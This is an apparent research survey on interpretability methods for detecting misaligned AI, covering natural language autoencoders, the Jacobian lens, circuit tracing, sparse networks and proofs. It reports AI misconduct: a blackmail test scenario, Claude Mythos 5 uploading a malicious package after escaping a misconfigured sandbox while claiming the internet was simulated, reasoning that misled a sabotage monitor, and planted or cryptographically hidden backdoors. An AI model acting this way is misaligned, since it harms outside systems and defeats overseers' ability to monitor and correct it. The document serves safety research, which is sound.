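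Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over many tokens and try to confirm them by other means. They did this when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched. This case is better evidence than many of the planted ones because nobody had planted the flaw and the training data independently confirmed the explanation.

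In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces the influence of features supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before calling the calculator and relied mainly on that result.

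NLAs can also help measure whether a model recognises a test without saying so. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of such recognition in 16% of cases, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a common coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. The researchers had no direct record of what the model believed, so they checked the measure by changing things that should affect that belief. The signs became more common when they steered the model towards test awareness, and generally less common when they made prompts more realistic. These percentages are useful for comparing tests but aren't estimates of how often the model recognises one. In the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

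An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of description. For now, this makes NLAs more suitable for investigating a suspicious episode than for monitoring everything a model does.

*Activation oracles* are more direct, because researchers can ask them specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model thinks it is in a test. But researchers have to train them on activations whose contents they already know, and a question can lead an oracle to make a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA also makes mistakes, but it isn't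 asked a question that could suggest an answer.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a tool that takes less compute, the *Jacobian lens*. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The older logit lens does something similar but works badly in early layers, which represent words differently from later ones.

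To correct for the difference, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. They average these effects over a thousand texts to get a matrix J_ℓ. The readout for an activation h is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U turns the final layer into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from the use that one particular text makes of it.

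The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Over many categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers had built the lens from effects on what the model says, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In a better test, they had the model copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, though neither word was in the sentence.

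Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of each concept into the part made of lens directions and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new item among the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. A small part of an activation can therefore control what a model reports, which is a good reason not to rely on reconstruction scores alone.

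Anthropic calls the part of Claude that the lens reads a *global workspace*, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked this part, Claude still chatted normally but lost its more complex reasoning. If plans to deceive people depend on the same kind of reasoning, this would be the right part to examine for them.

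In a simulated company where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the list included "leverage" and "threatening" before the model wrote anything. It also included "fake" and "fictional". To see whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments like "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. These results agree with Anthropic's earlier steering experiments on the same model with other tests.

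The blackmail case also gives a reason not to treat these words as evidence of intent. The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so an alarm triggered by "leverage" or "threatening" could have gone off for a model that then behaved well. Segerie's example of a feature that responds to guns raised the same problem.

The lens can also miss things. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage written in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word appeared only if they asked when the events took place. The model can evidently use information that the lens doesn't show, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might escape the lens in the same way. The lens can also only show concepts that fit into a single token.

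Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, so the method isn't confined to Claude. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and discards most of the groups that give poor readouts. They say it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but caution that the result is preliminary.

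### What internals added to the investigation of real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to have no internet access, but they were misconfigured. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that the model believed this, but it now says it relied too heavily on the model's own account.

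The investigators used both black-box and white-box methods to find out whether Mythos 5 really believed it:

| What the investigators did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems; the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the incident |
| Added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload | It said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but took harmful actions about as often |
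| Told the model that its answer to a question about harm would be private | It admitted possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13% |
| Looked for uncertainty in activations where the model called the internet simulated | Signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text |
| Applied NLAs to 234 actions where the model called the internet simulated | Descriptions suggested that it was real in 44 cases (19%) |

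The last two rows are the white-box evidence, which Anthropic calls only weakly suggestive. The difference in uncertainty is small. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often NLAs describe a simulated network as real when the model has no doubts, especially since NLA outputs contain many false claims. The black-box experiments found larger effects, and they would support Anthropic's main conclusions, that Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted evidence in a biased way, even without the white-box evidence.

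White-box methods did address whether the model doubted its own story, which its behaviour left open. When Mythos 5 said in answer to questions that its actions were harmless, NLA descriptions of 103 out of 2,430 answers repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification, so the NLA may simply have described the text. The investigators had a better comparison for another Claude model involved in the incidents. They found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers where it said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on with its task, and no reliable signs in answers where it stopped. Ten cases are too few to settle what the model "knew".

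Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions the most, because its researchers have more experience interpreting them. But written reasoning also misled one of its monitors, which was designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. In this case developers could correct for misleading reasoning without looking inside the model.

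The incidents also show a limit that white-box and black-box methods share. Anthropic had used NLAs in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but its pre-release audits didn't indicate misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted targets and gave mixed signals about whether the internet was real. Tools that read activations reveal only what a model computes on the inputs it receives, so auditors still have to think of the right situations to test.

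### How far planted flaws stand in for natural ones

Most of the success rates come from models in which researchers deliberately planted a flaw. Researchers can check a method's answer because they know what the flaw is, but the way they plant it can make it easier to find. The model in Anthropic's auditing game was trained on documents that named and explained its bias, so a tool that turns activations into words, such as an NLA, could find a ready-made phrase for it. A model that learned to please its graders by trial and error might have no such phrase, and its NLA might describe a series of odd habits without naming their cause.

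The Jacobian lens faces the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues report that "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts from a model trained to exploit reward-model errors, and "secretly" and "trick" in those from a model trained to write malicious code. This is encouraging because the words appeared on ordinary prompts, where the models' behaviour showed no sign of these aims. But the results show only that the lens works when a model has a bad aim it could put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even if mechanistic methods can detect it. The older methods may do better than the newer ones at finding flaws of that kind.

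Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers trained the model in the auditing game to conceal its motive, whereas the version of Opus 4.6 that answered in Russian concealed nothing. Other planted flaws are easier to find. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but the case for needing interpretability is mainly about covert sabotage. So NLAs might expose a natural schemer more often or less often than the 12–15% success rate suggests.

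The evidence so far favours white-box tools most when investigators see odd behaviour that they can't explain or trace to the training data. The tools also help when a model may have recognised a test without saying so. They are less useful for detecting a property that researchers can already define and label, because a plain probe is usually enough, and they can't yet establish what a model intended. The Russian answers are a better template for future tests than most of the auditing games, because the flaw arose by accident and the researchers later confirmed its cause. A developer could give several such cases to two teams who don't know the causes, let only one team look inside the model, and count how many causes each team finds.

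## How much of a network can be explained, and can the explanation be checked?

A tool can help investigators find the cause of one odd behaviour while most of the network remains unexplained. But to argue that a model contains nothing dangerous, developers need to know how much of the network their explanation covers, and they need a way to check whether it is true. Researchers have tried to measure both, and the results are weaker than some of the best-known scores suggest.

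### What a score of 98% leaves out

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and turns it into a much longer list z, in which each entry is the strength of one feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c).

It then rebuilds the activations from the features, x̂ = W_dec z + b. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, which penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can copy the activations without making them more readable, while a very large λ makes it leave out most of what they contain.

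A low value of this sum doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. As Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation could reconstruct all of them perfectly, using one feature at a time, and tell researchers nothing. Researchers therefore also replace the model's activations with the reconstructed ones and see how much worse its predictions become. The usual score is

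loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original),

where L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructed activations, and L_ablated is its loss when researchers set the activations to zero.

Suppose these losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 10. The score is 7.8/8, or 97.5%. This overstates how much the autoencoder has captured, because setting the activations to zero ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The loss still rises by 10%, from 2.0 to 2.2. Under the scaling law that Filan used in his exchange with Shah, a model trained with about a seventh of the compute would also have a loss of 2.2 (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7).

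Gao and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from one layer near the end of the model. It scored 98.2%, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Greenblatt had warned about this kind of gap.

A bigger dictionary would help, but perhaps not enough. The reconstruction error fell predictably as the researchers added features, but their formula fitted the data much better when it included a minimum error that no number of features would remove. That remaining error may come from noise in the activations, or from structure that a list of features can't represent. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more features to reach the same error.

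Feature labels can also be misleading. One feature responded to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" was too broad, but it got a high score under the method from OpenAI's 2023 project, because that method mostly rewarded a label for covering the cases where the feature was active and did little to penalise it for covering cases where the feature was inactive. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

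These figures are for a 2023 model, and newer tools are hard to compare with it. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders still leave out 20–40% of the variance in a model's activations, though they have the harder task of describing those activations in ordinary text.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's method for tracing the steps in between. Mostly the same team applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

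The researchers first train a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers but replaces the blocks of neurons with sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and is trained to imitate what the blocks at that layer and all later ones would add to the stream. Because these features imitate a step of computation, rather than only describing activations as a sparse autoencoder does, researchers can trace the influence of one feature on another. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

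The imitation isn't perfect, so for each prompt the researchers add an *error term* wherever the features' output differs from the real one. They also make the attention layers move information exactly as they did in the original model. The adjusted model then produces the same output as Haiku, and it is simple enough to take apart because the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight. For example, if a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the Texas feature's input. An *attribution graph* shows each of these components as a point and each contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps only the parts that affect the output most. This typically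 removes about nine tenths of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) sorted the remaining features into groups by hand. The Dallas features activated a group for Texas. The word "capital" activated a group that prepares the model to name a capital, and both groups led to "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route.

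The graph always reproduces Haiku's output because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The researchers had to test it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step, at least for this prompt.

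It is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because it would very likely miss the computation that mattered. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and the method would reveal a quarter of schemers without any false alarms. If it finds nothing, the estimate falls only to about 7.7%. (The method's success rate on schemers could be higher or lower than its success rate on prompts.)

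Without the error terms, the replacement model is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer language model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. The replacement gave the same next token only half the time. For Haiku, the features left unexplained about 22% of the activity they were meant to reproduce. The mechanisms can also differ even when the outputs match. The researchers made the same change to the activations in the original model and in the version with error terms. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

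Some of the failures are relevant to safety. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled letters and capitals, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because error terms made up almost all of the graph for the scrambled words. People who attack models often use strange inputs, and tools trained on ordinary text are likely to be worst at explaining those. The graphs also normally show only active features, although a model's behavior may result from a feature being suppressed. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and it may make up an answer when a familiar name suppresses them.

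The original method also didn't explain why the attention layers attend to some words rather than others. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it. The graph showed only that "Sally" had come from the earlier "Sally". When Haiku chose 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer to the label of the correct option but didn't show how it had picked that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain what the attention layers attend to. This fills an important gap but doesn't remove the error terms.

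Larger dictionaries can capture more of a model, but they also split it into narrower features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them, because the method had divided "say 'during'" into many narrower features. The features became narrower still as the dictionary grew, so researchers have to put more of them back together to see what the model is doing.

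### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which produced the small circuits Gao used to defend full reverse engineering. The team set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, and their sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

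The researchers gave the models 20 simple Python programming tasks and searched for the smallest part of each network, called a circuit, that could still do each task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening mark and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The whole circuit has nine connections. The model can still do the task when everything else is removed, but does much worse when only the circuit is removed.

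The researchers used their explanation of another circuit to make a prediction. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets. It did when the researchers tested it, and ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. This is stronger evidence than the removal tests, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit. A safety inspector would also want explanations that can be used to predict failures.

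The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. A company that could train an ordinary model for $100 million would have to spend $10 billion to $100 billion on a sparse one. Filan had agreed with Shah that a hundredfold cost was probably too much, and he was thinking of the one-time cost of understanding a network. A sparse model would also cost more every time someone used it. Gao and colleagues think better engineering could reduce the cost, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

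Even these small models were hard to interpret. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work to interpret. Circuits for more complex tasks often still contained neurons that served several functions. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some supporting parts had another 1,217. The researchers therefore doubted that anyone could have found this circuit without knowing which task to look for, and an inspector looking for an unknown danger wouldn't know that.

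*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* applies the idea to single weights. In an ordinary network, the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits. The 2026 paper reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks can be explained one at a time, which wasn't true of the ordinary network tested for comparison. This makes sparse networks look even more readable, but it doesn't reduce the compute they need.

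Sparse models might still help people understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building a sparse counterpart of a frontier model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would be less work than explaining everything. But someone would have to choose examples of deception to train it on, and might leave out the kind that matters. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

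### When many explanations fit

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may not be the only one that does. For example, a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both procedures always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

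Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations in more than 500 ways on average, which gave about 45,500 explanations. They then started from two possible procedures and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both procedures fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

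The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, which is encouraging because language models do many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

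These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the result may not carry over to language models, although they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives some reason to think the problem persists in language models. It reports that researchers can find several different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. Some of these explanations may be true together. Haiku, for example, seems to use two routes at once to get from Dallas to Austin.

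Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If people only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. This is reasonable for XOR, because researchers can test all four combinations of inputs and every perfect circuit gives the same answers. But nobody can test more than a tiny share of the inputs a language model might receive, so underspecification remains a problem. Two explanations of the bookkeeping system might fit every ledger the investigators have and still predict different behavior when nobody is auditing.

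Investigators who can look inside a network can also choose between explanations by changing an intermediate step and checking whether the output changes as each explanation predicts. But when Méloux and colleagues started from procedures and used this kind of test, both procedures passed. The prediction about long lists is a better kind of test because it applied the explanation to cases beyond those that had produced it. Several explanations might still lead to the same prediction, so investigators would need to look for inputs where the predictions differ.

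### Turning an explanation into a proof

A mathematical proof would be a stricter check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could prove how accurate a network was by trying all of them. They then tried to prove it with less calculation, using what they knew about how the network worked.

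The network has one attention head. It attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers has hardly any effect. The researchers could therefore check a much smaller set of simplified inputs and deduce what the network must do on the rest.

| Proof | Number of calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
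| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. If the order of the numbers hardly matters according to the explanation, the proof still has to allow for the largest effect that order could have. An explanation that describes the network more faithfully leaves less room for such effects, so it gives a tighter guarantee. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network. They also found some evidence that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

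This makes proofs useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper, points out that researchers can find an explanation by any method and then use a proof to test how accurate and simple it is. An explanation that merely sounds right won't shorten a proof by much unless the proof gives up most of its guarantee. A developer who cares only about one property can use any explanation that leads to a short proof of it, so proofs don't have to identify the one true explanation.

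The method is still far from working on a language model. The networks studied had one layer and no blocks of neurons, and even for these, the shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues say the main difficulty is that errors with no apparent structure build up from one component to the next. Suppose a network has 100 components and each adds an unexplained error of up to one unit. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they will usually add up to about 10 units or less. But a proof has to allow for 100 units unless it can rule out all the errors having the same sign. In a deep network, this can make the guarantee worthless even if the actual errors are small. Testing every input instead is impractical because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the text.

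A guarantee of average accuracy also doesn't rule out rare dangers. The second proof in the table allows the network to fail on almost 800,000 inputs, although it actually fails on about 13,000. A guarantee that loose could easily hold for a system that steals only when it controls a company's bank account. Gross and colleagues can in principle prove other properties, but only if someone states them mathematically. "Picks the largest number" is easy to state this way, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of "doesn't deceive its users", so for now a developer wouldn't know exactly what to prove.

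### What the theorems rule out

Even finding the right circuit may be too hard in general. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible sets of neurons, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, studies how hard such searches are. Méloux and colleagues cite it as evidence that going through all the possible circuits of a complex model isn't feasible, and that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits.

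A result of this kind means that no practical method is likely to solve every case, though some cases may still be easy. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is also intractable in general, but delivery companies find good routes every day. Interpretability researchers also take shortcuts, such as testing components one at a time or training a network to learn which parts it can do without. But a slightly longer route uses only a little more fuel, while a circuit that leaves out one rarely used connection may have left out the dangerous part. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for people who want a useful signal than for those who want a guarantee.

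Cryptography gives a stronger result. Under standard assumptions, somebody could build a network with a hidden behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with access to every weight, so no efficient method can work on every possible network. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, accepts this and says that a deceptive AI about the size of GPT-3 could in principle hide its deception from any friendly AI that would fit in the universe.

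But *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that developers need to inspect only the networks that training produces, not every possible network, and that training can find only certain kinds of algorithm. The essay compares this to software, where no method can prove what an arbitrary program will do, but programmers have proved important properties of real operating-system code. On this view, whether anyone can detect deception in trained networks is a practical question of which methods are developed first and how much they cost.

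Ordinary training probably won't hide a behaviour behind a cryptographic lock. Training improves a network by small corrections, each of which has to reduce the error a little. A cryptographic lock is useless until every part of it is right, so the partial steps toward one wouldn't reduce the error. The argument is weaker if somebody hides the behaviour on purpose. An employee with access to the weights, or a capable AI system that helps to build its successor, wouldn't have to rely on training to produce the lock.

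This reply also defends black-box methods. Srivastava used cryptography to show that a network can have a trigger that testers will never find but that real use always sets off. If trained networks rarely contain anything that well hidden from people who read their weights, they may rarely contain anything that well hidden from testers either. The worst cases are bad for both kinds of method, so these theorems don't give developers much reason to prefer one to the other.

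The theorems show that no efficient inspection method can give a guarantee for all networks, but developers need to know how often training produces networks that are hard to inspect. Neither the theorems nor the essay shows this. The essay appeals to a belief, which it attributes to almost all AI safety experts, that a friendly and much more capable AI with access to the training process could guarantee that a smaller system is safe. Even if they are right, developers would first need such an AI and a reason to trust it. The essay also says that its scenarios are only plausible and that none is more than 50% likely. Such scenarios are enough to rebut the claim that interpretability can't work, but they don't rebut the claim that it will probably fail.

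Its most hopeful scenario would make full reverse engineering unnecessary. Engineers can tell whether a bridge will stand without tracking every atom in the steel, because the atoms affect the bridge only through a few large-scale properties, such as heat and strain. Networks may have a similar *separation of scales*. Deception is a large-scale behaviour, and if only a few such behaviours are active at any token, a monitor could check for it with little compute and without explaining all the smaller-scale processes.

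Anthropic's graphs provide some support for this. In the Dallas example, a few groups of features were enough to predict what would happen when researchers replaced Texas with California, although the groups left out most of the detail. But the researchers formed those groups by hand, in a case where the method had worked, and they describe the complexity behind even simple answers as massive. The growing difference between the replacement model and the original is also a reason for doubt, because small-scale errors shouldn't matter much later on if the scales are really separate. It's not clear whether this difference comes from the network itself or from the tool. Researchers could find out by building better replacement models and checking whether the large-scale predictions stay accurate over many layers, on prompts not chosen for their simplicity.

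## Weighing the two difficulties under a deadline

Researchers may eventually learn how much of a large network they can explain, but developers and funders have to choose what to work on before then. They might conclude that alignment badly needs interpretability but that interpretability is unlikely to arrive in time. It isn't obvious what they should do in that case, so a simple model that combines the two difficulties is helpful. The numbers in it are illustrations, not forecasts.

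### Need multiplied by progress

Choose a standard of understanding, such as a useful signal or a guarantee. Let t be the chance that researchers reach that standard before developers build a dangerous system. Let b be the chance that alignment succeeds if they reach it in time, and a the chance that it succeeds if they don't. The overall chance of success is

t·b + (1 − t)·a.

The difference b − a measures how much alignment needs interpretability, and t measures how achievable interpretability is. If a research project raises t by a small amount δ, it raises the chance of success by δ(b − a).

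Suppose one funder thinks alignment will almost certainly fail without a guarantee, so a = 0.05 and b = 0.60. A project that raises the chance of getting a guarantee in time by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × 0.55 = 0.00055. Another funder thinks alignment has about an even chance of succeeding and that a useful signal would help a little, so a = 0.50 and b = 0.55. A project that raises the chance of having the signal in time by 2 percentage points is worth 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The second project is worth nearly twice as much, although the second funder thinks interpretability matters far less.

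That ranking is fragile, because if the first project raised t by 0.002 instead of 0.001, it would be worth 0.0011 and rank first. Nobody can estimate a young science's chance of success precisely enough to tell one in a thousand from two in a thousand, so the model can't determine which project to fund. It is more useful for finding which of its numbers two people disagree about.

The two funders disagree about alignment's chances as well as about the standard. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance without even a useful signal can't reasonably give it only 5% without a guarantee, because researchers who lack a guarantee may still have a signal. For the second funder, even a guarantee that made success certain would add at most 0.50 to the chance of success, so the first project would be worth at most 0.0005.

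Funders could also spend the money on raising a directly, for example through better training data. If this raises a by ε and leaves b unchanged, it is worth (1 − t)ε, because it helps only when interpretability doesn't arrive in time. The first funder, with t = 0.01, should prefer the direct work if ε is more than about 0.00056, and the second, with t = 0.5, should prefer it if ε is more than 0.002. But better training data would probably also help a developer who has good interpretability tools. If it raises b as much as a, it is worth the full ε whatever t is, which makes direct work look better.

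Each of the four positions in the debate corresponds to a different choice of numbers:

| Position | a | b | δ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very hard without reading the internals | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.00055 |
| Alignment doesn't depend on interpretability | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Partial understanding is worth having | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Networks are more readable than people thought | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.0055 |

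The second row represents Segerie's position, and he would add that ε is large. If the same effort could raise a by 0.002, and t were 0.1, direct work would be worth 0.0018, eighteen times as much as interpretability. Nanda thinks t is close to zero for a guarantee but not for a signal, so he works on the signal. The last row differs from the first only in δ. Cammarata's evidence is about how readable networks are, so it could persuade people to raise δ but not to change a or b. Someone who accepted all of it but kept Segerie's view of how much interpretability is needed would raise δ in the second row to 0.1, and the gain would still be only 0.001.

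### Two mistakes about need and difficulty

In the model, t does not depend directly on b − a, so interpretability could be unachievable even if alignment will fail without it, though people sometimes argue otherwise. If a = 0.05, b = 0.60 and t = 0.01, the chance of success is 5.55%. Someone who believes those numbers should be alarmed, and has a reason to look for more time or not to build the system. A great need can raise t indirectly by attracting money and talented people, but anyone who relies on this has to show that money and people are what the field lacks.

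Interpretability research can be useful even if interpretability is hard. The value of more research depends on δ, which can be large enough to matter even when t is small. Most arguments that interpretability is hard are also about guarantees, so they are weak evidence about whether researchers can get a useful signal. Difficulty does count against the research if no amount of work will overcome it, because δ is then close to zero as well. Sceptics who want to persuade funders should therefore argue that more effort won't help, which is harder to show than that current methods fall short.

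### What the model leaves out

In the model, interpretability either arrives in time or doesn't. Amodei wrote in 2025 that it is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance helps developers find more of an AI model's problems. A project that aims for a guarantee may produce a useful signal along the way. If the first funder thinks a signal would raise the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10, and the project raises the probability of getting a signal by one percentage point, this adds 0.0005 to the project's value and nearly doubles it. The same reasoning supports Leo Gao's defence of ambitious research, as long as the by-products are useful.

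The model also treats a, b and t as independent, but the same facts could make networks both hard to align and hard to read. A network that thinks in concepts people lack would probably be both. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

| | a | b | t | Gain from interpretability, t(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks are fairly simple | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Networks are strange | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

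The average gain is 0.03. Averaging each of the three numbers first gives a = 0.45, b = 0.75 and t = 0.26, and a gain of 0.078, more than twice as much. This second figure is too high because it ignores that interpretability is most likely to arrive where people need it least. That pattern weakens the case for relying on interpretability, even for people who think that on average it is both needed and achievable.

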